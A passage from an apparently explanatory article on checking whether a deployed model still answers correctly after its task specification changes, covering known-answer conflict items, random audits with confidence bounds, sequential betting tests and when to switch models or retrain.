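This gives the true accuracy if the judge's error rates have not changed. A judge that also fails to apply the new rule will approve far more than 20% of the wrong answers, so its approval rates need checking on conflict items.

### Known answers and random audits

A developer who knows that the specification has changed can quickly check whether the model has adapted by using a few problems with known answers. For example, the developer could solve 20 problems for which the old and new rules give different answers, then mix them in with the ordinary prompts. A model that follows the new rule with 90% accuracy should solve about 18, and a model that still follows the old rule will solve none.

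Random audits can also catch changes that the developer doesn't know about. The developer picks answers at random, and a person works out whether each one is right. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 60 audits is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

After 60 audits without an error, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 audits without an error.

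The limit applies to the whole stream of prompts, so it can hide a small group on which the model always fails. If 2% of prompts contain a new rule, a random audit of 60 prompts has a 30% chance of including none of them. Input detectors can't identify wrong answers, but the developer can audit 60 of the prompts a detector flags and get a separate limit for that group.

### Monitoring continuously

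The calculation for 60 audits assumes that the developer chose that number in advance. A developer who instead runs an ordinary statistical test after every audit and raises the alarm at the first significant result will eventually raise many false alarms. Sequential tests avoid this problem.

One type works like a series of bets. The developer starts with a score of 1 and, to test whether the error rate is above 5%, multiplies the score by 4 after each wrong answer and by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, after each right one. If the error rate is 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring continues. If the third, fifth and eighth audits find errors, the score passes 20 at the eighth, reaching about 27, and the developer raises the alarm.

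These multipliers suit large failures. At the 64% error rate in the worked example, the alarm would typically come within about five audits, but at a 10% error rate the score would tend to shrink. With multipliers of 2 and about 0.95, the test would eventually detect a rise to 10%, though this might take well over 100 audits. A long run of right answers also leaves the score close to zero, so the developer should start a new test whenever the specification changes.

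*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) extends this kind of test to a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data, including verdicts from a language model acting as judge. In simulations comparing two models, the extra verdicts made the test more likely to detect a difference. But the method assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both models, which might not be true if only one of them follows the new rule.

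### Matching the method to the change

The best check depends on which of the five kinds of change has occurred.

| Kind of change | Signal without correct answers | Check with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Values outside the trained range | Compare each value with the range used in training | A solver, or audits of the flagged prompts |
| Larger or harder instances | Confidence or entropy, averaged over many answers | A program that checks solutions |
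| New wording or answer format | Ask again in the training wording and compare the answers | Audits of prompts where the two answers differ |
| A changed rule | Compare the text with the template, then calculate the old-rule score | Conflict items with known answers |
| A changed objective | The same comparison, then score the answers by the old objective | Conflict items, or a checking program for the new objective |

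Confidence estimates work best for the second row, because difficulty tends to make a model less certain. They work worst for the last two rows, where a model can solve the old problem with full confidence. When only the wording changes, the correct answer stays the same, so if the model's answers to the two wordings really differ, at least one is wrong.

The developer should decide in advance what error rate is acceptable and what to do if the model exceeds it. If the model fails most of the conflict items, or a sequential test triggers an alarm, the model should immediately stop answering the affected prompts, though it may still be safe to use on the others. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that finding out where an existing model works is often more practical than building one that works everywhere.

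The base model is a good replacement only if it does better under the new specification, which the developer can check by giving both models the same questions with known answers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest using the likelihood ratio to decide automatically whether a specialised or a general model should answer each question. That could work for a question on another subject, but for a one-word change to the rule, comparing the question with the template is safer. If neither model is accurate enough, a person or a conventional solver has to take over.

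Retraining makes sense when the change will last or similar changes are likely to follow. The new training data should vary the rule, since a model trained only on J = 11 could fail again when the rule next changes. If the failure comes only from the answer format, a clearer instruction or a more tolerant scoring program may be enough.
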